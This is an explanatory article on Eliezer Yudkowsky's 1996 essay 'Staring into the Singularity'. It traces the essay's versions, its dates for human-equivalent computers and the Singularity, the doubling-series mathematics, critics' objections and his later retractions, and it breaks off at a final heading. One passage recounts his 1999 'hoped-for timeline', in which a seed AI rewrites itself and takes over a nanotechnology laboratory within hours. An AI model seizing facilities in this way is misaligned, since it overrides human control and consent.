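# Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" and its early dates for the Singularity

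## The essay, its author and its surviving versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American then aged 17, published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in November 1996. In Yudkowsky's early usage, the Singularity is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, after which people can no longer predict what happens. He argued that once computers did the research that makes computers faster, runaway progress would follow within a few years. He revised the essay until at least 2001, and the year given for the Singularity differs between copies. It is 2035 in a passage from an early version and 2021 in a passage from a late one. Critics and defenders still cite such dates when they judge his record as a forecaster.

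The wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives Yudkowsky's year of birth as 1979. He never attended college and taught himself, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He later co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and founded LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality. He is best known today for warning that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone.

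In 1996 Yudkowsky was a newcomer to the Extropians list, an e-mail list for transhumanists, people who hope to surpass human limits through technology. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a message of 2 December, Yudkowsky (1996) told the list that he had put up his web pages while his creative abilities had failed him, and that he expected to go back to work and mostly stop posting. He also claimed special authority on the Singularity as an "Algernon", his word for a person with some mental abilities raised at the expense of others. He said that being one had shown him from both sides how hard it is to imagine a smarter mind.

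### Vinge's Singularity and Moore's law

Yudkowsky took the idea from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He described four ways this might happen. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

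All of these except the biological route depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge expected the event within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To keep his own forecast from moving later as time passed, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

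Vinge expected a runaway because smarter minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still smarter minds on a shorter time scale. He was following the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had described an "ultraintelligent machine" able to design better machines than itself. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Vinge added that people would then have to discard their old models of the world, and so would lose the ability to predict what followed. He also distinguished a mind that thinks like a person but faster, which he called weak superhumanity, from one that thinks better. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

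Vinge allowed that the Singularity might not happen. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the estimate of Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years off. A minority thought the largest computers of the day already had at least a thousandth of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off early in the new century because nobody could automate the design work needed for further gains. Even with enough hardware, he expected many false starts in the software, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become much more powerful than the brain. Yudkowsky's dates also depend on the brain's computing power, which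 is uncertain, and they make no allowance for software delays.

Both men reasoned from Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of computing power. Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on the cheapest integrated circuits was doubling roughly every year, and he expected 65,000 components by 1975. He later changed the doubling period to about 24 months, as *Anticipating the singularity* (2008) recounts. A popular version uses 18 months, which Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* translates into growth of 60 per cent a year, or some 33 doublings over fifty years. Yudkowsky used both the 18-month and 24-month periods within the same month of 1996. Across the fifteen or twenty doublings then thought to separate computers from brains, the six-month difference shifts a forecast by eight to ten years.

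Moore's law is so prominent in accounts of the Singularity that many writers came to use the word for the accelerating curve itself. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, objected to this use and reprinted his March 2000 letter to the magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, correcting a columnist who had defined the word by the pace of change and graphs of processing power. By his account, the word first described mathematical functions that go to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a breakdown in our understanding of the future, and finally infinities again. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, kept Vinge's sense, the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The 1996 essay uses both senses, since it is about incomprehensible minds but takes its dates from a curve that goes to infinity.

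In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's book *True Names* from the library. A sentence on page 47 described a point in history where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. When he read it, he thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay and, he added, "got large chunks of it wrong."

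### The announcement and the contents of the essay

Yudkowsky (1996) announced two new web pages late on 18 November 1996 in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, and said that in his humble opinion they would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". He described the first, "Staring Into The Singularity", as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and as an explanation of why it is futile to discuss life after the Singularity. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. The second, "Algernon's Law", was a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology. The announcement gives no date for the Singularity.

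The early essay's wording survives in quotations, mainly two passages that Yudkowsky posted in December 1996 and a longer extract that the economist Robin Hanson posted in September 1998. These quotations cover much of the argument.

*Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Hanson, 1998) reproduces an extract in which Yudkowsky projects the growth of the planet's computing power, nearly all of which is in human heads at the start. If progress continues at its old rate, computers reach human equivalence around 2035, meaning that a machine performs as many operations per second as a brain is thought to perform. Ten years later, humans account for a vanishing share of the total. Yudkowsky calls this projection very pessimistic because it assumes that ordinary people keep making the improvements. If human-equivalent computers do the work instead, each doubling of their speed halves the wait for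 the next, and computing power goes to infinity in a few years. He considers even this pessimistic, because it improves only the speed of thought and not its quality.

It is somewhat unclear how seriously Yudkowsky meant the passage. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a same-day reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) said the passage was an introduction to explosive growth and positive feedback, never a technical argument, and was not plausible as an actual scenario. He wrote this nearly two years after the essay was published, and the messages of November 1996 are much less guarded.

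A second part defines smartness. Yudkowsky (1996) quoted the definition for a sceptic on the list in a second *Re: Singularity-worship* message, dated 3 December. Smartness is the measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. These depend on the mind's "semantic primitives", the units it takes in at a glance, and on the structures it can build out of them. For example, a fluent reader sees a whole word where a small child has to assemble letters. Yudkowsky compared the gap between inventing an idea and comprehending it to the gap between P and NP in complexity theory. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly.

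He built on this to describe what he called a Perceptual Transcend. It occurs when the structures of one generation of minds become the primitives of the next, so that everything the earlier minds could invent is obvious to the later ones. A mind one such step beyond ours would take in all human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture. Yudkowsky thought that enough computing power could bring this about by brute force. He left open whether the new mind would also form a new kind of thought, and he conceded a worst case in which all progress runs automatically and no conscious creativity remains. He regarded a single Perceptual Transcend as a Singularity for all practical purposes. He told the list that he had come up with the concept in perhaps thirty seconds.

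The essay's argument about smartness supports its claim about incomprehensible minds and does not depend on any date. If Yudkowsky was right about smartness, the Singularity would be as incomprehensible in 2100 as in 2021. Otherwise, very fast computers would produce only what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

Yudkowsky based the Interim Meaning of Life on an argument about goals. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, as when someone crosses the room to get a tissue to stop an itch. The chain ends in desires from evolution or upbringing, and he argued that these have no justification of their own. A true Meaning of Life would be a goal that justified itself. He could not find one, so his interim goal was to find one through the Singularity, on the assumption that a smarter mind would succeed. He thought the same reasoning showed that the "Powers", the minds that would exist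 after the Singularity, would be ethical, because any mind that questions all its goals would also reach the question of meaning. He wrote that if life had no objective meaning, then ethically speaking he did not care whether the Powers used people for spare atoms.

By September 1998, Yudkowsky was no longer sure that ethics would stop the Powers from taking humanity apart, though he was still sure that they would be ethical.

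Under the Interim Meaning, Yudkowsky held that everyone should reach the Singularity as fast as possible, so he wanted to bring forward the date he was predicting. In the message of 2 December he ranked practical enhancement of human intelligence as the first priority, followed by nanotechnology, faster computers and artificial intelligence. He put artificial intelligence last because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything so complex. The essay's dates therefore came from a calculation about computer hardware, although he expected the nearest gains to come from enhancing human minds.

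### Versions and the years in them

The essay first appeared on a personal page at the host Tezcat, the address in Yudkowsky's signature of 3 December 1996. By September 1998 his signature linked to a page under the Pobox service, though Hanson still quoted from the Tezcat copy that month. Yudkowsky gave his documents version numbers, as programmers do with software, and the highest recorded for this essay is 1.2.5. A catalogue entry dates *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) to 27 May 2001. In 2023 the programmer George Hotz recommended that version as one of five links that had shaped his thinking. Yudkowsky himself labelled the essay obsolete and later disowned everything he had written before 2002.

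Later readers have sometimes mistaken a revised copy for the original. In the LessWrong comments on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, one reader asked how an essay from 1996 could mention the Singularity Institute, which was founded in 2000. Another replied that the earliest version they could find was an update from 2000, with links to the new organisation added. A year given in a copy headed "1996" may therefore have been written four or five years after the original essay.

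The best-known date, 2021, comes from a later copy of the essay's opening lines. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), a blog post on online communities, reproduces them. Yudkowsky has the reader take current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and "the numbers match in: 2021." He then remarks that he would like to do it sooner. The opening question in Papworth's copy matches the catalogue entry for version 1.2.5 word for word, so 2021 was very likely in the text by May 2001.

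| Text | Date | Year named | What the year stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | November 1996 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Tezcat copy, in Hanson's extract | By 18 September 1998 | Around 2035 | Human equivalence at the old rate of progress |
| Update with links to the Singularity Institute | 2000 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Version 1.2.5 | 27 May 2001 | Unconfirmed, very likely 2021 | Human equivalence, if the opening matches Papworth's |
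| Copy that Papworth quoted | By 11 October 2005 | 2021 | Human equivalence, on the plainest reading |

In the quoted passages, Yudkowsky wishes to bring the Singularity about sooner, but he gives no year by which he meant to do so and no year for the Singularity itself. In the essay, the speed of computers and the power of the brain "match" in 2021, and the runaway would take a few years more. The line about 2021 comes straight after the word "Singularity", though, so a quick reader could easily take it as the date of the event.

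A single copy of the essay could have contained both years, since they come from different passages and Hanson left gaps in the extract. Yudkowsky may also have arrived at 2021 earlier than the surviving evidence for it. Ten days after the announcement, in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to a stranger whom *Fortune* had interviewed. He put the Singularity in approximately 2025 and recommended the essay as an expansion of the argument. The figures in that letter imply that computers would match the brain about three years earlier, in 2021 or 2022.

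## The argument from faster computers to 2021

The gap of about three years in that letter comes from the doubling argument, the essay's claim that each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next. Yudkowsky had made this argument to Robin Hanson on 16 November 1996, two days before he announced the essay. Hanson had pointed out that intelligence might become harder to increase so quickly that smarter minds would need more time for each further step. Yudkowsky answered that minds did not need to get smarter, because faster computers alone would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty.

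### The doubling series

In the opening lines that Papworth copied, Yudkowsky states three slightly different versions of one law. The first is that computing speed doubles every two years. The second is that it doubles every two years of work, since chips get faster only because engineers make them faster. The third is that it doubles every two subjective years of work, where subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. While the engineers are human, all three versions fit the record equally well, because a year of an engineer's experience takes a calendar year. Their predictions differ when the engineers are programs running on the chips they design.

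Suppose that AIs reach human equivalence and take over the work of making computers faster. They take two years to double computer speed the first time. They then think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work fit into one calendar year, the two after that into six months, and so on. The first n doublings together take 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years.

| Doublings | Speed, compared with the start | Calendar years passed |
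|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.996 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 4, less two minutes |

The total stays below four years no matter how many doublings are added, and at four years the speed has no finite value. The AIs would not notice the doublings coming faster, because each one takes two years of their own time.

The total is always twice the first interval, so an 18-month doubling time gives three years instead of four, which fits the gap in the letter. In this sum, the designers also wait for a full doubling before they move to faster machines. If they benefited from each small improvement immediately, a two-year doubling time would put the limit after about 2.9 years.

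Others reached the same result. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting out this "speed explosion" in 1985. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. Speed then follows Moore's law if people add knowledge at a steady rate, but becomes infinite at a finite date if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed.

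Chalmers separates this from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a smarter one. Either could happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other. If each machine took two subjective years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and this went on indefinitely, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

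### The year in which the numbers match

A simple calculation dates the start of the series. If the brain performs B operations per second and a computer performs C, the computer needs log₂(B/C) doublings to catch up, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait. The essay's opening lines give the resulting date, 2021, without values for B, C or the doubling time, but figures in circulation at the time are enough to redo the calculation.

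In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 trillion operations per second. He noted that the doubling time had once been two years and that the latest data suggested it might be as short as twelve months.

The brain is much harder to measure. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, an article in the journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. The retina seems to process about ten images of a million points each second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Bostrom also counted the signals crossing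 the brain's synapses, and his upper figure was about 10¹⁷.

Later estimates still differ. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain. AI Impacts' *global computing capacity* gives a median of 10¹⁸ for the known estimates.

Starting from Bostrom's supercomputer, these figures give the following years for human equivalence:

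| Operations per second in a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | 2007 | 2012 | 2016 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper figure) | 2014 | 2021–22 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁸ (AI Impacts' median) | 2017 | 2027 | 2036 |

So 2021 was a reasonable result. Sixteen doublings of 18 months each take exactly 24 years, from December 1997 to December 2021, and raise the supercomputer's speed to almost 10¹⁷. This does not prove that Yudkowsky used those inputs, because a two-year doubling time and a brain estimate of 6 × 10¹⁵ give the same year. The date also depends on the choice of machine. A personal computer was roughly 10,000 times slower than the fastest computer, so at 18 months per doubling it would reach the same speed about twenty years later.

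It is less clear what is supposed to happen in 2021. The sum can date only human equivalence, because none of its three inputs concerns anything after computers reach that point. The series then adds four years and puts the Singularity at about 2025. The messages of November 1996 support this reading. In one, Yudkowsky says that computing power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence, and the *Fortune* letter implies a similar gap. Chalmers, however, lists Yudkowsky as predicting a singularity by 2021.

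The later text is less precise, since what Yudkowsky would like to do sooner is almost certainly the Singularity. By then he may no longer have cared about the difference. In September 1998, he told Hanson that with computing power equal to a brain's and a Manhattan Project, he could build a transhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. On those figures, brain-level hardware in 2021 would mean a Singularity by 2027, with most of the delay coming from programming.

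Yudkowsky also had a label for forecasts that left out the runaway. In September 1999, when a member of the list asked about a figure of 2020 marked "CRNS", he said the letters stood for "Current Rate No Singularity". Such a date assumes that progress continues at its present pace and that nothing drastic happens first. The 2021 calculation fits this description, so the best reading is that 2021 is the date for human equivalence and about 2025 the date for the Singularity, though the later text may not distinguish the two.

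### Testing the premises

Yudkowsky said in 1998 that the passage was only an illustration. Hanson replied that it was by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages. Members of the Extropians list had been testing its premises since 1996.

Some disputed the doubling itself. Michael Lorrey corrected the period to 18 months for computers of equal cost. Eugene Leitl denied that there was a steady doubling, because memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. He expected a jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a halt at the limits of the process that prints circuits on chips, until nanotechnology arrived. A different rate would change the date and length of the series but not its shape. A halt before human equivalence would be more serious, because it might delay the start of the series for decades.

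The argument depends mainly on the step from calendar years to subjective years. The day after Yudkowsky's message, Hanson told him that this step needed a more detailed argument, and William Kitchen then supplied one. Human designers do not speed up as chips improve. If they did, each doubling would still take two years of their own time but less time on the calendar. Kitchen also gave a reason to doubt this argument. Computers were already helping to design their successors, through simulators, layout programs and even spreadsheets, and the number of designers had grown, so the minds behind the historical curve had never been constant. He expected intelligent machines to bring a shorter doubling time that still stayed roughly the same from one doubling to the next. In 1998 Damien Sullivan made the same point about design software.

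In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998 or were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to about nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones. If so, the tools contribute little, and the speed of human thought determines the rate of progress. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together. He admitted that he did not work at Intel and was guessing. Even if his guess is wrong, Kitchen's conclusion does not follow automatically, because progress made by slow people with fast tools is little evidence of what happens when the people speed up too.

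Hanson objected in 1998 that over half a century doubling times had not changed in proportion to the number of people doing hardware research. He did not think that doubling their number next year would double the pace, and he added that many people working on computers in 1700 would have achieved little. This is a good argument against a model based on headcount, but the doubling argument is about speed. A hundred researchers working for a hundred years can build each result on the last, which ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year.

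A related worry does apply to speed, because each doubling may need more work than the one before. If the work grows by a factor r each time, the series takes 4/(2 − r) years when r is less than 2, and never finishes when r is 2 or more. The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against runaway growth in general, stresses that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that is about 15 per cent more work each time, and at that rate the series would still end within five years.

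A bottleneck is a more serious problem for the argument. Thorstad also argues that improvement can go no faster than its slowest necessary part, and faster thinking does not by itself make a factory work faster. If each doubling needs six months to build the chips in addition to the design time, n doublings take n/2 + 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years. This total has no upper limit, and the interval between doublings approaches six months. Growth would then be ordinary exponential growth, which is still very fast, since twenty doublings would take 14 years instead of the 40 that human designers need, but speed would never become infinite. Any fixed delay, even a single day, has this effect. In 2008 Yudkowsky avoided the problem by supposing that robots and sensors sped up along with the minds.

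The argument is weakest in its use of the phrase "human equivalence". The calculation of the date uses the phrase only for raw speed, but the series needs a machine that can do an engineer's job. Hanson raised this in 1996 when he wrote that computer power does not equal smartness. Kitchen replied that the scenario assumes computers with human-level intelligence at the outset. That assumption gives the series the machine it needs, but it leaves 2021 unsupported, because the calculation doesn't account for when anyone will write the software. Chalmers makes the same criticism. He thinks software has been the biggest bottleneck in AI, so hardware trends are a poor guide to dates.

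Yudkowsky (1998) conceded part of this in *Singularity Analysis*. He allowed that a crude seed AI, a program designed to improve its own code until it exceeds human intelligence, might need a hundred times the power of a brain or might manage with a tenth. If computing power doubles every two years, the first figure delays the date by about 13 years and the second brings it forward by almost seven. He also thought a seed AI might stall at the human level through two or three more doublings of power, though for no more than ten years.

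Errors in the brain estimate change the date less than their size suggests. A thousandfold error is about ten doublings, so it moves the date by 20 years at the essay's rate of two years per doubling, or by 15 years at 18 months per doubling. It can move the date in either direction, and when Yudkowsky lowered his estimate in 2001, the date became earlier. But AI Impacts reports estimates from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a range of 38 doublings, or about 77 years at the essay's rate, which is far too wide to support a forecast of a single year.

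Physical law also rules out infinite speed. Chalmers accepts this but thinks it matters little, since human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits and machines could still far surpass brains in a short time. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter examined what such a speed-up would amount to in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. If a whole simulated society speeds up together with its surroundings, its members notice no change, because everything they could compare themselves with has sped up too. Only outsiders see an acceleration, and the society soon becomes too fast for them to follow. On Hutter's analysis, a pure speed explosion need not make anyone more intelligent.

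Chess provides similar evidence. A post on the CITP blog shows that the playing strength of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. Chess ratings are only one measure of ability, and linear gains were still enough for programs to surpass every human player. Even so, the chess record is a reason not to treat a doubling of speed as a doubling of intelligence.

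### What Yudkowsky later kept

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky used almost the same mathematics as in 1996. He imagined researchers running as software on the chips that their own factories produce. If y is the subjective time that has passed and computer speed is eʸ, then dy/dt = eʸ. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity at the finite time C. He could now also account for interruptions in progress. If chips stagnated for ten years of research, a civilisation running 64 times faster than ours would get through those subjective years in about eight weeks.

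Yudkowsky rejected nearly everything else. He called Moore's law "a red herring" and said that nobody could use it to forecast when AI would arrive. Although he had told Hanson in 1996 that speed was enough, he later described the scenario as not the tiniest bit realistic, and as a way of avoiding the interesting part of the problem, smarter minds. He wrote that a chimpanzee cannot do in 100 years what a human does in 95, although the two share about 95 per cent of their genes.

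In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve minds. He noted that other writers had proposed formulas for sharp accelerations in economic or technological growth, but that few had tried to formalize Good's thesis. He kept the feedback loop from his 1996 essay but treated the rate of return, which the essay had fixed at one doubling every two subjective years, as an open question.

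The dating step of the argument fared worst. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked the whole practice of predicting when AI will arrive by comparing hardware with brains. The piece appeared in December 2021, the year in which his own figures for hardware and brains were once supposed to match. One of his targets is Moravec's earlier forecast that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the brain, by about 2010.

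Scott Alexander notes on the blog Astral Codex Ten that computers reached Moravec's projected level in 2008, two years early, but that human-level AI did not follow. One possible explanation is that training a program takes far more computation than running it. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky accepts that point but thinks Moravec made a more basic mistake by assuming, without grounds, that an AI would need the same processing power as a brain. The 2021 calculation in Yudkowsky's own essay rests on the same assumption.

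## How the date moved to 2008 and was then withdrawn

Ten months after the *Fortune* letter, which put the Singularity in about 2025, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the most probable year was 2008. He kept giving dates until at least January 2002. Some were predictions of when the Singularity would happen, some were ranges that he thought would probably contain it, and others were years by which he wanted to bring it about.

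| Date of statement | Years given | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1997 | 2008, and 2025 at the latest | Prediction |
| 1 September 1999 | 2020 if left to others | Prediction |
| 1 September 1999 | 2005 | Target |
| 18 October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | Hoped-for timeline |
| 1 January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| 17 January 2001 | 2008, possibly as late as 2020 | Prediction and range |
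| 16 October 2001 | 2005 to 2020 | Range with nine-tenths of the probability |
| 22 January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Range |

Yudkowsky first named 2008 in 1997, but in 1999 he expected other people to need until 2020. He kept the earlier dates for what he hoped to achieve himself.

### The extrapolation of 1997

The year 2008 first came up in a conversation with Dan Clemmensen, a list member who also expected the Singularity soon. Yudkowsky had written that it could happen at any time. When Clemmensen placed him in the "any day now" camp, Yudkowsky replied that he meant this "more in the sense of potential than probability". He thought the World Wide Web already had more than enough computing power to "wake up", and that he could do the necessary programming on the computer in front of him if he knew how. By October 1997 he no longer saw hardware as the main obstacle,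 although the essay's dates depended on it. He expected it to be several years before anyone put large sums into the project, and gave two-to-one odds that the Singularity or the destruction of the world would follow within two years of that investment.

Yudkowsky estimated the most probable year using what he called "my oddest calculating method yet". Between 1980 and 1995, he said, the estimated date had moved from 2035 to 2020, one year earlier for each year that passed. If this continued, a forecast made in year t would be for the year 2035 − (t − 1980), or 4015 − t. The forecast year equals the current year when t = 4015 − t, which gives the middle of 2007, or about 2008. He found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta." He was much firmer about the latest possible date, writing that the Singularity would occur by 2025 because by then the world would have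 gone through well over a century of change at the pace of 1974.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, objected the same day. He doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted a Singularity in 2035, or had even heard of the idea. Yudkowsky had lent out his books and answered from memory. He believed that Vinge had conceived the idea in 1979, and that Moravec had made the first calculation for human-equivalent AI, which gave 2035, in about 1980 or possibly 1984. If he remembered correctly, 2035 was a date for human-level machines, not the Singularity. He named no source for 2020. If Moravec did the calculation in 1984, the estimates moved by 15 years in 11, and the same method gives the second half of 2005.

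Finney had the impression that the Singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years away, as AI had since the 1950s. He thought people could guess at the next ten years of technology but knew almost nothing about what came after twenty, so they predicted wonders for that later period. Yudkowsky replied that the early AI forecasts had been "wild optimism", not extrapolations from past progress, and added, "2008? How safe is that?" Finney had the better of this part of the argument. A date eleven years off was certainly not a safe one, but that is no reason to believe it, and two forecasts, one of them half remembered, cannot establish a trend.

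Finney was less successful on hardware. He expected computer technology to hit "a big wall" within ten years, because electric fields would cause problems as the features on silicon chips shrank, and he saw no practical replacement for silicon. Yudkowsky answered "Yawn" and listed possible ways forward, from copper circuits and parallel processing to nanotechnology. Hardware did keep improving, and the fastest computers reached Moravec's projected level in 2008, but the Singularity did not follow.

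### Target dates and the race with nanotechnology

On 1 September 1999, Yudkowsky told a list member that AI researchers would need until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not running things, but that he would like to have the job done by 2005.

On New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the list in a post titled *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. The post gave a target date of 2010, assuming that work started soon. In the plan itself, he preferred 2005 and stated that the target was "not the most likely date". He wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course.

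The target came from comparing two of Yudkowsky's "Current Rate No Singularity" dates, which assume no runaway progress. He put nanotechnology at 2010 and AI at 2020. He feared that a war fought with nanotechnology might kill everyone, so he wanted AI to come first, which meant bringing it forward by at least ten years. He thought this plausible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. He put uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040, too late to come before nanotechnology. The year 2010 was therefore a deadline rather than an estimate of how long it would take to build an AI.

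He proposed to gain the ten years by creating an industry that would grow as fast as the Web had. Open-source programmers would develop a basic AI architecture, and businesses would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write. Their improvements would help a nonprofit institute build a seed AI. He guessed that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. He conceded that a seed AI by 2010, "much less 2005", would be a "zero-to-sixty stunt".

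Yudkowsky's most precise date for the Singularity comes from "*My* hoped-for timeline", a list in *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999). Nothing much happens in it until July 2007. The Singularity Institute, which did not exist when he wrote the list, then announces that it is testing an AI. On 8 January 2008 it runs a seed AI on the world's spare computing power, which people donate to charity for one day each month. The program starts rewriting itself at 9 a.m. and takes over a nanotechnology laboratory at 10. The Singularity occurs at 2 p.m., with "no time to panic". Yudkowsky concluded that this is how "we ought to run things", so the date is not a forecast.

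Yudkowsky sometimes denied that he made forecasts at all. In a statement that mentions the Singularity Institute, and so probably dates from 2000 or later, he wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date". He thought he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity in 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, and said the Institute would like to finish in 2008 or so. "Target date" is a fair description of that plan, but he plainly gave predictions in the messages of 2001 and 2002.

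### The reasons given in 2001

In January 2001, Yudkowsky listed positions he had changed over the years, including his date for the Singularity, which had "moved from 2025 to 2008". Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, cheered the news but did not believe it. Fehlinger, a programmer who had been reading Yudkowsky's pages since 1997, also remembered an earlier date of 2035. He expected the technology of 2008 to be far too crude to match biological machinery, even if someone combined all the computers on the planet. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on a breakthrough in software or a new kind of hardware.

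Yudkowsky replied with four reasons, the first about software. He had once pictured the whole human race linking its computers to build a seed AI, but he wrote that he had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.

Yudkowsky had also lowered his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence. The brain's basic parts run at only about 200 cycles per second, so it has to use enormous numbers of them at once. A spreadsheet on a processor that slow would also need massive parallel power, even though its sums are small. Yudkowsky concluded that much of the brain's power goes into operations that a fast chip could do one after another, and he cut his estimate "by three or four orders of magnitude".

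At 18 months per doubling, such a cut removes ten to thirteen doublings and brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years. The move from 2025 to 2008 is 17 years, which corresponds to a cut by a factor of about 2,600, so this reason could account for the entire shift. The same range of cuts reduces Bostrom's upper figure for the brain from 10¹⁷ operations per second to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. Starting from the fastest supercomputer of 1997, machines would reach that level between 2002 and 2007.

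The argument about slow neurons is a good reason to think a computer might need less computing power than a brain. It does not show how much less, and Yudkowsky gave no calculation for his figure of three or four orders of magnitude, each of which shifts the date by five years.

His third reason was that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. To a lesser extent, so had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the idea of the Singularity. The last reason was that his question had changed. He used to consider how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. Someone planning around an uncertain event should choose a year well before the middle of the range, so part of the move to 2008 may reflect caution in planning rather than a new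 belief about AI.

None of these reasons explains why Yudkowsky had already named 2008 in 1997, when his only argument was the line through two old forecasts. The same year appeared again in the hoped-for timeline of 1999. Since the date stayed the same while the arguments for it changed completely, it probably did not depend much on any of them.

Yudkowsky kept a margin around the 2008 date. When Fehlinger joked that 2008 would come before he paid off his mortgage, Yudkowsky warned him not to rely on that, because the range went up to 2020. He made the range more definite in October 2001, after Eugene Leitl remarked on the list that anyone who predicts 2040 or 2050 can avoid looking foolish by escaping into a nursing home or cryonic storage. Yudkowsky answered that fear of embarrassment was a poor basis for strategy. He put a 90% probability on a Singularity between 2005 and 2020, or between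 2005 and 2025 if nobody organised a drive for it. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, but called a Singularity in 2050 "absurd" unless there was a nuclear war or a violent revolt against technology.

The following January, Yudkowsky repeated the range of 2005 to 2020 and called 2008 to 2015 the more likely part. He later explained that 2008 to 2015 had been his real, intuitive guess, and that he had moved both ends outward until an earlier or later Singularity seemed unlikely. Both 2020 and 2025 passed without a Singularity.

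### What Yudkowsky withdrew

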